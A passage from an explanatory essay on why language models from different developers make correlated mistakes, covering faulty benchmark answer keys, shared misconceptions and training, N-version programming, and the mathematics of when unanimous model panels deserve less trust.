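One faulty question involves the apparent angles between four stars and asks for the ratio (1 − cos *a*) ÷ (1 − cos *b*). The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because a cosine is never more than 1, so neither part of the ratio can be negative. The model's answer was 2 − √2, which also follows from the reference solution's algebra once the arithmetic in its last line is corrected. The grader's mistakes were often just as obvious. One program gave no credit for *P* ÷ (3√6) because the same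 quantity appeared in the reference solution as √6 *P* ÷ 18.

For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that a single model, GPT-5.6-Sol, had failed, so the audit did not test unanimous panels. But its figures suggest that other models failed the same faulty questions. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the reviewers removed 86 faulty questions out of 202. Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0% on the full set, or about 95 correct answers, and 75.7% on the remaining 116, or about 88. That leaves about 7 correct answers on the 86 faulty questions. The same subtraction gives 7 or 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the original key, then, three models from three companies appear to have all failed the same seventy or so questions. The estimate is rough because the team also reran the models and fixed a few grading mistakes.

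The rise in scores is weaker evidence than the reviewers' reasons, because removing questions that a model failed raises its score no matter why it failed them. The two remaining benchmarks offer a better check. The experts reviewed every question they selected from these, whether or not a model had failed it, and found faults in 51 of the 106 questions.

### When the key is right

A unanimous panel that contradicts a key is more likely right than wrong only if wrong keys that every model opposes are more common than real mistakes that every model makes. In Yue and Vance's test, the first kind made up about 1.2% of all questions and the second at most 0.15%, so the panel was usually right when it objected. Suppose another test had the same share of wrong keys that every model opposes, but the models agreed on a real mistake on 2.9% of questions, the rate for Kohli's nine judges. Fewer than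 three in ten unanimous objections would then be correct.

Strong models answering factual exam questions are a favorable case. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) covers a less certain one, testing three models on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. On 134 of the 1,500 questions (8.9%), every usable answer was the same and differed from the key. The study treats these only as candidates for review, because when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) gives a similar warning about science questions, since only one of three questions checked by hand had independent evidence that the key was wrong.

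An audit by another model does not settle whether the answer key is wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among their twelve models, to audit their medical keys. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous on 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed (61%), but objected to only 60 of the 445 that divided the four leading models (13%). This gap would appear if the questions that every model missed had more faulty keys, but also if the auditor shared the panel's misconceptions, because it would then object to the key wherever the panel did. Nananukul and Kejriwal had no clinicians rule on the keys, and they describe the questions as needing review rather than as confirmed errors.

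The same auditor has made confident mistakes elsewhere. A project that used Claude Opus 5.5 to check published astrophysics papers announced 872 major errors. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, reports that the astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of them and found that the first was a perhaps generous description of results that the evidence supported. Durrett concludes that many of the errors were the AI's own. Torrey examined only a few claims, and criticizing a paper is a different task from checking an exam answer, but the case is a reason not to treat a model's objection as proof of an error.

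### What blind reviewers add

A blind reviewer works out the answer without seeing the key or the models' answers, and without knowing why the question was selected. This prevents the reviewer from accepting a fluent explanation of why the key is wrong. It also makes the reviewer's agreement with the models more informative, because the models' answer did not influence it.

Ansari and colleagues came close to this for two of their benchmarks by asking experts to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. For the other four, reviewers saw the reference solution, the model's response and an AI-generated preliminary review. Two people reviewed 196 of these questions and disagreed on 56 (29%). Most of those disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, but in 22 cases (11% of the questions) the reviewers disagreed about whether the model had made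 the error at all. A third reviewer settled each disagreement, but could not remove any influence the AI-generated review had on all the reviewers.

Blinding doesn't help if people check only the questions where the models' answers differ from the key. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of models on statistics exams, reviewers examined the questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and they corrected two keys. This method takes little work and finds keys that mark the models' correct answers wrong, but it misses wrong keys that match the models' answers. Reviewers can find those only if they also check questions where the models and the key agree.

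*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) gives real examples of how such mistakes could arise. The study tested five models on 59 questions about European Union laws that were first published with errors and later corrected by the EU. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous original version. One of these was about a safety test for plastics that touch food. The corrected law makes the test mandatory, but all five models answered that it was optional. If a benchmark's makers had copied their key from the original text, all five wrong answers would have been marked correct. A blind reviewer who consulted the same text would have confirmed the mistake, so reviewers also need a source without the error.

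### How wrong keys distort measured correlation

A few wrong keys can make independent models look closely related. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Suppose also that the key is wrong on 2% of questions, which is about the share of Yue and Vance's questions with known wrong keys (85 from MMLU-Redux and 29 new ones).

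Out of 10,000 questions, 200 then have a wrong key. Both models give the same right answer to 162 of these, and the grader marks both wrong. On about 25 more, at least one model is actually wrong but neither gives the keyed answer, so the grader again marks both wrong. On the 9,800 questions with a correct key, both models are wrong on 98 and choose the same option on about 33 of those. Altogether, the grader marks both models wrong on about 285 questions, and their answers match on 195 of them, or 68%. With a perfect key, their answers would have matched on 33% of the questions both were marked wrong on.

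The distortion grows with the models' accuracy, because accurate models make few real mistakes to dilute the false ones.

| True accuracy of each model | Measured error correlation | Measured agreement when both are marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.03 | 38% |
| 90% | 0.14 | 68% |
| 95% | 0.27 | 87% |

The true values are 0 and 33% in every row. Wrong keys alone can therefore make the mistakes of more accurate models look more similar, the pattern that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both reported. The HELM data that Kim and colleagues used consist of MMLU questions, according to the description of Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*. Wrong keys therefore probably account for part of the rise in similarity with accuracy in those data.

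Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the overall level of agreement. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. Even if all of those questions had wrong keys, two independent models with a true accuracy of 70% would give the same answer on about 45% of the questions that both were marked wrong on. Kim and colleagues measured 60% for models of average accuracy.

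Figures for the strongest models are the most sensitive to errors in the answer key. For example, the errors of Hossain and colleagues' three leading judges had a correlation of 0.56. If 20 of the 400 labels in that test were wrong, three independent judges who were actually right about 97% of the time would produce nearly the same correlation and accuracy. The correlation therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing how many labels were wrong, which this calculation does not establish.

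Correcting an answer key can also raise the measured correlation between models' errors. If the key contains the same mistake the models make, their answers count as correct until the key is fixed, and then they count as shared errors. Researchers who correct only the questions where the models disagree with the key will therefore tend to make the models look more independent than they are. A fair estimate also requires checking a random sample of the questions where the models agree with the key.

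## Why separately built models share mistakes

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer, even when none of them has been given another's output. Researchers have proposed several causes and have studied some of them by working through individual questions or running controlled tests. But the evidence for the most commonly named cause, overlapping training data, is mostly indirect. Another possibility is that the models have little in common and some questions are hard for all of them.

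### Shared conventions and misconceptions

One way to look for causes is to read the questions that a whole panel of models got wrong. Liu did this with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which come from four developers. On 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, all four gave the same answer and the grader marked it wrong.

| Subject of the question | The panel's answer | The answer key |
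|---|---|---|
| Acidity during a titration | pH 4.26 at 25% and 8.52 at equivalence | 4.26; 8.52 |
| Physics, several correct options | 1, 2, and 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Enthalpy of formation | 1,900 kJ per mole | 11.44 kJ per gram |
| Absorption line from a distant source | based on the 21 cm line of hydrogen | cold atomic interstellar gas |
| Revolutions in a synchrocyclotron | 2,500 | 3,536 |
| Product of a fluorination reaction | the difluoro compound, without its full stereochemistry | the compound with its stereochemistry |

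In the first two, the models gave the answer in the key, but the grading program did not recognise it. Liu excludes both, which lowers the unanimous-error rate from 3.0% to 2.0%, and treats the other four as genuine errors.

Some of those four are doubtful too. The enthalpy of formation is the heat a compound takes in or gives off when it forms from its elements. For a compound that weighs about 166 grams per mole, 1,900 kJ per mole equals 11.44 kJ per gram. Chemists normally report the value per mole, as the models did, so their answer is wrong only if the question asked for kJ per gram. In the fluorination question, all four models found the right product but left out the labels that specify how its atoms are arranged in space.

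The two physics questions come closer to a shared mistake. In the question about a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, the answer key's number of revolutions is the panel's number multiplied by the square root of 2. All four models apparently treated one step differently from the key, perhaps the voltage that the particles meet on each pass. The absorption line question is a less clear example. Liu blames the models for associating the line with the 21 cm line of hydrogen, but that association looks right. The hydrogen line has an energy of 5.9 microelectronvolts, and the expansion of the universe over the stated distance would reduce it to roughly the 3.9 microelectronvolts in the question. If the models went wrong, it was probably in the next step, when they had to say what kind of gas absorbs the line.

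Perhaps two of the six cases involve a shared mistake about science, and two more involve a convention about how to state an answer. Liu inferred these causes by reading the answers and did not test them. The grader may also have rejected other correct answers, since it marked the panel's majority answer correct on only 36.9% of the GPQA questions, which is low for models of this strength.

A shared convention can still cause errors. Someone who needs the enthalpy per gram and overlooks the unit will get the wrong number from every model on the panel. A human chemist might make the same slip, which suggests that the models learned the habit from textbooks and papers.

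Models also share mistakes in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that when several models missed a problem from MATH, a large set of competition problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The problems aren't multiple choice, so the models are unlikely to have matched by guessing and probably made the same mistake in their reasoning.

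### Answering the familiar version of a question

A model can mistake a question for a famous one it resembles and answer the famous one instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture or putting a list in order. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle that the researchers had altered. For example, some models gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed.

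This tendency would make models agree, because a famous riddle usually has one well-known answer. That agreement is an inference, since the study doesn't report how often the models' wrong answers matched on these tasks. But the mechanism resembles the enthalpy case, in which every model gave the usual answer and the answer key had an unusual one.

The 8% is a rough figure. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the 18 models tested, assigned the causes after reading one wrong response for each model and task. A second model agreed about the main cause in 84% of cases. The figure also depends on the mix of tasks. Misreading a picture accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers also kept a task only if at least one model had failed it while they were writing the benchmark. The share would presumably be much higher in a set of altered riddles.

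### Habits that do not depend on knowledge

Models can agree even when a question has no correct answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 prompts, each containing a string of 32 random characters and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. Several pairs of models tended to choose the same letter, and the correlation reached 0.35 for some pairs.

The measure was Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each model uses each letter. If both models used the four letters equally often, a kappa of 0.35 would mean that they chose the same letter for 51% of the strings instead of 25%. Because kappa already accounts for any overall tendency to choose one letter, something in the individual strings must have led both models to the same choice. For example, both might favor a letter that appears in the string.

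The pattern was similar whether the models always gave their most likely answer or answered with some randomness. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that shared factual knowledge cannot be the only source of agreement, and the experiment supports this. But the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes on real questions come from such habits, because a real question usually gives a model some reason to prefer an answer, and a random string doesn't.

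In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied letter preferences on real questions by asking 24 models 500 MMLU questions four times each, moving the options so that the correct answer appeared once under every letter. Ali then looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together for reasons other than overall skill.

The strongest such pattern depended on the letter of the correct answer. When a correct answer moved from B to C, the models' results on that question began to resemble their results on other questions whose answer was C. Most of this came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. Without that model, the pattern was no stronger than differences in skill could produce. Ali also counted a question as correct only if the model got it right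 with the answer in each of the four positions. A faint pattern remained, due mainly to two pairs of near-duplicate models, including Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B.

A letter preference can therefore look like a shared gap in knowledge, but in this test it was largely confined to one weak model. Stronger models have milder letter preferences. When Kohli had nine judges choose between two responses, all nine leaned towards the one labelled A, despite instructions to ignore the order. But such preferences explain little of the correlation in Kohli's main test, because reversing the order of the labels hardly changed that correlation.

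The way an operator runs a panel can also create shared errors. Ali found that one model's answers to different questions varied independently when each answer had its own random seed, the number that sets the random choices behind a response. When the questions in a run shared a seed, or shared worked examples in the prompt, groups of answers were right or wrong together. One model copied the answer letters from the examples. Ali tested small models one at a time, but the members of a panel usually share a prompt too, so its defects reach all of them.

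Some shared defects make models fail together more often than others do. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that joint failures became about 4.3 times as common when a group of models received instructions that severely conflicted with the task. Milder errors in the evidence given to a group of current models had no detectable effect.

### Common training

Developers train their models on large amounts of public text, much of which is probably the same. Some also use distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's output. Most put their models through similar post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Any of these could introduce the same mistake into models from different companies.

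More closely related models make somewhat more similar mistakes. Liu measured the average error correlation for three kinds of panel.

| Panel | Average error correlation |
|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.68 |
| Different models from one family | 0.52 |
| Models from different families | 0.47 |

Most of the correlation between models' errors remains when the models come from different developers. Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The three highest correlations were all between models from different companies: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.56).

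Zinner grouped 127 models by the questions they failed and compared these groups with a grouping by the models' six developers. The match was 0.012 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce.

These results could mean that companies use such similar data and methods that it hardly matters who developed a model, in which case the whole industry is a monoculture. They could also mean that training matters little and the correlation comes from the questions. Knowing who developed a model isn't enough to decide between these interpretations, because we still wouldn't know what text the model learned from or whether it learned from a rival's output.

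An experiment could separate the two by training models that differ only in how much of their data they share, then comparing their mistakes. Studies of released models cannot do this, since those models also differ in size, design and post-training. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute correlated errors to shared training data and objectives, but they inferred this from observed agreement and did not vary the training. Ali also did not test why the near-duplicate models failed together.

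The clearest sign of a common source is an error that researchers can trace to a particular document. For example, five models all reproduced uncorrected versions of European Union laws, and the simplest explanation is that they had learned from the uncorrected text or from something based on it. But this happened on only three questions, far too few to estimate how much of the overall correlation comes from shared text.

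### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several teams write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method was rarely worth its cost outside safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

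The method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more.

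Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

Some of these failures came from shared misconceptions. Several conditions in the specification required the programs to compare angles, and four of the students compared the angles' cosines instead. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found nothing ambiguous in the specification that would explain these faults. Even the most experienced programmer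 of real-time systems in the group made several mistakes that others also made.

The paper explicitly limits its result to one small program. A program counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, so programs that failed together did not always produce the same wrong output. Comparing their outputs could have caught some of these joint failures.

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different programmers into the same faults. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out what this would imply. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each have written the program. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of their programs that would fail on it. Two programs drawn at random from this population would then both fail on *x* with probability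 θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

probability that both fail = *p*² + variance of θ

where *p* is the average failure rate. Independent programs would both fail with probability *p*², so the variance of θ is the excess. It is zero only if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Programs written entirely separately will therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others.

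The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, and two models answer every question independently.

| Questions | Share | Each model wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 10% | 1% |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 8% |

Someone who knew only that each model errs on 20% of questions would expect both to be wrong on 4%. Both are actually wrong on 8%, and the error correlation is 0.25, the same as the average Gorbett and colleagues measured. So a correlation of this size doesn't prove that two models share data, methods or misconceptions.

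Varying difficulty can also make a larger panel worse. On the hard questions in the example, most models are wrong, so adding more models makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, seven versions of a program work best and adding more raises the failure rate. In an extreme example, a single version does better than any larger number. In another, a designer who assumed that versions fail independently would expect five to reach a very low failure rate that actually required seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real patterns of difficulty and chose these patterns for illustration.

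*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the model to versions produced by deliberately different methods. It shows that using different methods lowers the probability of joint failure, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

But θ(*x*) is only the share of programs that fail on *x*, whatever the reason. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, points that form a 180-degree angle counted as a hard input because several students forgot about them, although the geometry is simple. The model therefore describes the effect of a shared misconception as well as that of a long calculation, and researchers need another measure of difficulty to tell which one caused the failures.

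### Does difficulty explain the correlation?

Two studies tried to control for difficulty and reached nearly opposite results. Kohli found that difficulty explained little of why nine judges did worse than nine independent ones would have. Zinner found almost no correlation between the typical pair of models after controlling for difficulty.

Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each pair of sentences. Kohli then sorted the pairs into three groups by disagreement, worked out how each judge tended to err in each group, and simulated judges with the same tendencies who voted independently. The simulated majority was right on about 94% of the pairs, while the real majority was right on 72.0%. Differences in difficulty between the groups explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. With ten groups, the figure rose to 13.5%. Across the three collections of sentence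 pairs tested, 66–87% of the shortfall remained unexplained.

Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among pairs with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserves the effect of difficulty for people but breaks any other connection between the judges. The average error correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

Zinner instead estimated difficulty from the models' own results. The study covered 395 models and 27,842 questions. It used an item-response model, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

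1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *b*)))

where *s* is the model's skill, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The method chooses these values to fit the record of right and wrong answers. Zinner then checked whether pairs of models still failed together more often than the fitted probabilities predicted.

Before the adjustment, the median agreement between pairs of models was 0.498 on CAPA, a chance-corrected measure that Goel and colleagues introduced. Afterwards, the median correlation between what was left of the models' errors was −0.018. These are different statistics, so the change from 0.498 to −0.018 is not a drop in a single measure. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. A separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions found a small positive connection between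 models from different families, estimated at 0.068.

Adjusting for question difficulty with an item-response model also removes the correlation caused by shared blind spots. Suppose nine in ten language models fail one question because it needs a long calculation, and nine in ten fail another because they share a misconception about an easy fact. The record of right and wrong answers can look identical for both questions. The item-response model will then assign both a very high difficulty and predict the failures, so neither question adds to the correlation that remains.

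As a smaller example, suppose four of five equally skilled models fail a question. The fitted chance of failure is 80%, so each of the four did 0.2 worse than expected, and the fifth did 0.8 better. These differences add up to zero. Multiplying the two differences in each of the ten possible pairs of models and averaging the products gives −0.04, whatever made the four models fail. With hundreds of models, the same calculation gives an average correlation very close to zero.

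The method would therefore produce a median of roughly zero even if nearly all the models shared many blind spots. The adjustment can still reveal pairs of models that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, as near-duplicates do. Zinner's result is good evidence that such pairs are uncommon, but Zinner cautions that it doesn't prove the models are independent.

Human disagreement avoids this circularity, but its weakness is that people and models find different things hard. Across 19 kinds of task, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between people's accuracy and models' accuracy. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and had little trouble counting objects, which the models did badly. Sentence pairs may not show such a strong reversal, but in Kohli's test, too, the judges' disagreement correlated only loosely with human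 disagreement (0.30). Some of what Kohli's method leaves unexplained may therefore be difficulty that affects only models.

The two studies differ on questions that people find easy but nearly every model gets wrong. Kohli's method leaves these joint failures unexplained, while Zinner's attributes them to difficulty. Kohli's figure probably underestimates how much difficulty explains, and Zinner's probably overestimates it.

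Comparing closely matched questions is a better way to tell the two apart. Kelly and colleagues wrote their tasks in families of four that need the same reasoning but differ in details such as names or layout. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The other three versions produced only 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts. An item-response model would rate the failed version as very hard, but the reviewers had checked that its logic matched the others', so some detail specific to that version probably caused the errors.

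Whether the wrong answers match is another clue to the cause, but Kohli's and Zinner's methods record only whether each answer was right or wrong. Models can go wrong at many points in a long calculation, so those that fail it may give different answers, while models that share a misconception tend to give the same wrong answer.

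## What full agreement implies in theory

One more agreeing model should raise trust in an answer only if that model was more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, its vote multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

chance that it agrees if the others are right ÷ chance that it agrees if the others are wrong

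When another model agrees, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by the chance that the model would agree with a right answer, divided by the chance that it would agree with a wrong one. For independent models that are right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, this ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, the factor in Condorcet's argument. A shared blind spot raises the chance of agreeing with a wrong answer, because whatever misled the other models will probably mislead the next one too. If most unanimous mistakes come from blind spots, the ratio can fall below 1, and each further agreement is then a reason to trust the answer less.

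### A common cause that catches every model

Let a share *c* of yes-or-no questions carry a common-cause error that makes every model answer wrongly. On the remaining questions, each model is independently right with probability *a*. A panel of *n* models then gives unanimous answers at these rates:

unanimously right = (1 − *c*) × *a*^*n*

unanimously wrong = *c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*)^*n*

The chance that a unanimous answer is right is the first rate divided by the sum of the two rates. With *c* = 0.02 and *a* = 0.8, 10,000 questions would give the following results.

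| Models | Unanimously right | Unanimously wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,840 | 2,160 | 78% |
| 4 | 4,014 | 216 | 95% |
| 9 | 1,315 | 200 | 87% |
| 12 | 673 | 200 | 77% |
| 20 | 113 | 200 | 36% |

Requiring the first few models to agree removes nearly all the independent mistakes, which fall from 1,960 with one model to 16 with four. The 200 common-cause errors remain however many models are added. Each new model's own mistakes also reduce the number of unanimous right answers by a fifth. A unanimous answer is therefore most likely to be right with four models. With twelve, it is less likely to be right than a single model's answer, and with eighteen it is more likely to be wrong than right.

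Putting these rates into the ratio above shows when the next agreeing model lowers trust:

(1 − *c*) × (2*a* − 1) × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − 1) < *c*

Here *n* is the number of models that already agree. When *a* is 0.8, the left side shrinks fivefold with each added model, so a rarer common cause hardly delays the turning point. If the common cause affects one question in a thousand instead of one in fifty, trust peaks at five models instead of four. It then declines much more slowly, and only at 25 models does it drop below trust in a single model. If the common cause affects one question in ten, six models in full agreement are less reliable than one model alone.

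A larger panel is still no worse at answering questions. In the example with *c* = 0.02, the majority of nine models is right on 96% of questions, and this figure approaches 98% as the panel grows. Aksu (2026) proves a general version in *Odds Law*. If a common factor sets every voter's chance of being right, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority of a very large panel is wrong exactly as often as that factor pushes the chance below one half. If a shared influence only lowers each voter's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the majority improves more slowly as the panel grows, but its accuracy still approaches 100%.

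As the panel grows, a larger share of its unanimous votes comes from the common cause. With nine models, the panel's unanimous answers are right 87% of the time, compared with 96% for all its majority answers.

One dissent in nine would be more reassuring than none. As with the five judges earlier, a dissenting vote rules out the common cause, so the votes can be counted as independent evidence. For independent advisers of equal accuracy, the chance that the majority is right depends only on its margin *d*, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show:

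chance that the majority is right = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *a*) ÷ *a*)^*d*)

An 8–1 vote has a margin of seven, so the odds that it is right are 4 to the seventh power, or 16,384 to 1. Even a 6–3 vote is right 98.5% of the time. A 5–4 vote is right 80% of the time and is the only split less reliable than a unanimous vote.

### Witnesses at an identity parade

Lachlan Gunn and colleagues worked out the same effect for identity parades in *Too good to be true*. They took their error rates from an earlier experiment in which people watched a simulated crime and then tried to pick out the culprit from six people. Witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time when he was there. When he was not, 80% of them still picked someone, so an innocent suspect had about a 13% chance of being chosen.

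The model also assumes that in 1% of identity parades, a hidden flaw in the procedure gives each witness a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, three unanimous witnesses make guilt about 94% probable. The probability falls to 88% with five witnesses, 59% with ten and 52% with thirteen. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one parade in ten thousand has this flaw, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

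Trust falls to 50% here because a biased identity parade carries no information about guilt, so only the starting probability remains. A blind spot that always produces the wrong answer pulls trust towards zero. Other hidden failures do less damage. Gunn and colleagues also consider a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. Contamination can make the test positive for either origin. If 80% of contaminated pots are British, then after a long run of positive results the probability that the pot is British is 80%. If the test still works on contaminated pots but less accurately, confidence falls at first and then rises back towards certainty.

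The paper connects its result with a Talmudic rule that a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty. Under the paper's assumptions, requiring at least one dissent on a court of 23 judges would have made false convictions much rarer. A commenter on Andrew Gelman's blog disputes this reading of the Talmud and thinks the passage means that a case should stay open to new arguments.

Gelman, a statistician, made a broader objection in a post. He found the mathematics interesting and most of the conclusions reasonable, if exaggerated. But he could not believe that adding more agreeing witnesses would eventually make their identification no more reliable than a random guess, and he suspected that the result depended heavily on an assumption of independence. He also noted that the paper has no data on real police identity parades.

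The model allows for one kind of dependence, since a biased parade affects all its witnesses. Within an unbiased parade, however, it treats the witnesses as independent and gives every culprit the same 52% chance of being recognised by each witness. Thirteen correct identifications in a row are then almost impossible, so bias becomes the only plausible explanation. But some real culprits are easier to recognise than others. If the model also assumed that one guilty suspect in twenty is so distinctive that every witness recognises him, thirteen unanimous witnesses would make guilt 95% probable instead of 52%.

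Derek Abbott, one of Gunn's co-authors, described a case of this kind when the paper came out. He told Ellis (2016), in *Overwhelming evidence?*, that if the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, you would expect them all to agree on who the kidnapper was. Gelman's objection therefore succeeds against the most dramatic claim. The result depends on how common easy identifications are compared with biased identity parades, and the paper has no data on either.

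### Questions that every model gets right

Language models also face many questions that they find easy. Let a share *e* of questions be so easy that every model gets them right, while *c* is again the share that catches every model. On the remaining 1 − *c* − *e*, the models are independent. The rates become

unanimously right = *e* + (1 − *c* − *e*) × *a*^*n*

unanimously wrong = *c* + (1 − *c* − *e*) × (1 − *a*)^*n*

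A larger panel is more likely to split on ordinary questions, so the last term in each line approaches zero as the panel grows. The chance that a unanimous answer is right therefore levels off at *e* ÷ (*e* + *c*). With *e* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.02, this is 0.3 ÷ 0.32, or 94%.

| Models in full agreement | No easy questions | 30% easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 95% | 96% |
| 9 | 87% | 95% |
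| 20 | 36% | 94% |
| Very many | towards 0% | 94% |

Trust no longer collapses. It still declines after the fourth model, but by less than three percentage points in total, and never drops below trust in a single model.

Far fewer easy questions would be enough to prevent such a drop. A single model's accuracy is an average of *a* on the ordinary questions and *e* ÷ (*e* + *c*) on the rest. A very large unanimous panel is therefore more reliable than one model whenever *e* ÷ (*e* + *c*) is greater than *a*, or equivalently when

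*e* ÷ *c* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

With *a* = 0.8, easy questions must be more than four times as common as questions that every model gets wrong. If blind spots affect 2% of questions, more than 8% must be easy.

Real panels appear to agree far more often than independent judges would. Nine independent judges who are each right 68% of the time would all be right on about 31 questions in 1,000. Kohli's nine judges, whose average accuracy was about the same, agreed on 319 in 1,000 and were right on 90.9% of those. Nearly all of that agreement must come from questions that lead the judges to the same label, and that label is right about ten times as often as it is wrong. If this pattern held for larger panels, unanimous answers would remain near 90% reliable as judges were added. It may not hold exactly, since a tenth judge would disagree with some of the nine's unanimous answers.

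### Lower than what?

Full agreement can warrant less trust than agreement in a smaller panel, a single model's answer or a split vote. Each comparison holds under different conditions.

A larger unanimous panel is less trustworthy than a smaller one if the added models are more likely to agree with a unanimous wrong answer than with a unanimous right one. This condition is easily met. It holds after the fourth model even when 30% of questions are easy, although the loss of trust is then too small to matter much. A unanimous panel becomes less trustworthy than a single model only if the panel is large and the questions every model gets wrong are common compared with those every model gets right.

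How unanimity compares with a split vote depends on how likely a blind spot is to mislead each model. The calculation so far assumes that a blind spot misleads every model, so a single dissent rules one out. If it instead misleads each model with a probability of 90%, one model in a panel of nine will often escape, and a blind spot can produce a wrong 8–1 majority as well as a wrong 9–0 one. The table keeps *c* = 0.02 and *a* = 0.8.

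| Blind spots catch | Easy questions | 9–0 vote is right | 8–1 vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | none | 86.8% | 99.99% |
| Every model | 30% | 95.1% | 99.99% |
| Each model with 90% probability | none | 94.4% | 97.4% |
| Each model with 90% probability | 30% | 98.1% | 96.4% |

In the last row, a unanimous vote is again more trustworthy than one with a dissent. Easy questions add right answers only to the unanimous votes, while blind spots that miss some models add wrong answers to the split ones. An operator therefore has reason to prefer a panel with one dissenter only where blind spots affect practically every model, or where easy questions are rare.

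### Predicting unanimous errors from correlation

The shares *c* and *e* are hard to know in advance. Liu derived a formula for the unanimous-error rate from average accuracy *a*, average error correlation *r* and panel size *M*, which researchers usually measure. The formula also requires *s*, the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the one wrong answer that the others tend to give.

The formula assumes that each question has its own level of difficulty, which sets the chance that any model gets it right. These chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with average *a* and enough spread to produce the correlation *r*. Given the difficulty, the models err independently. With *k* = 1 ÷ *r* − 1, the share of questions that all the models get wrong is a product of *M* fractions:

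all-wrong rate = (1 − *a*)*k* ÷ *k* × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 1) × … × ((1 − *a*)*k* + *M* − 1) ÷ (*k* + *M* − 1)

unanimous-error rate = *s*^*M* × all-wrong rate

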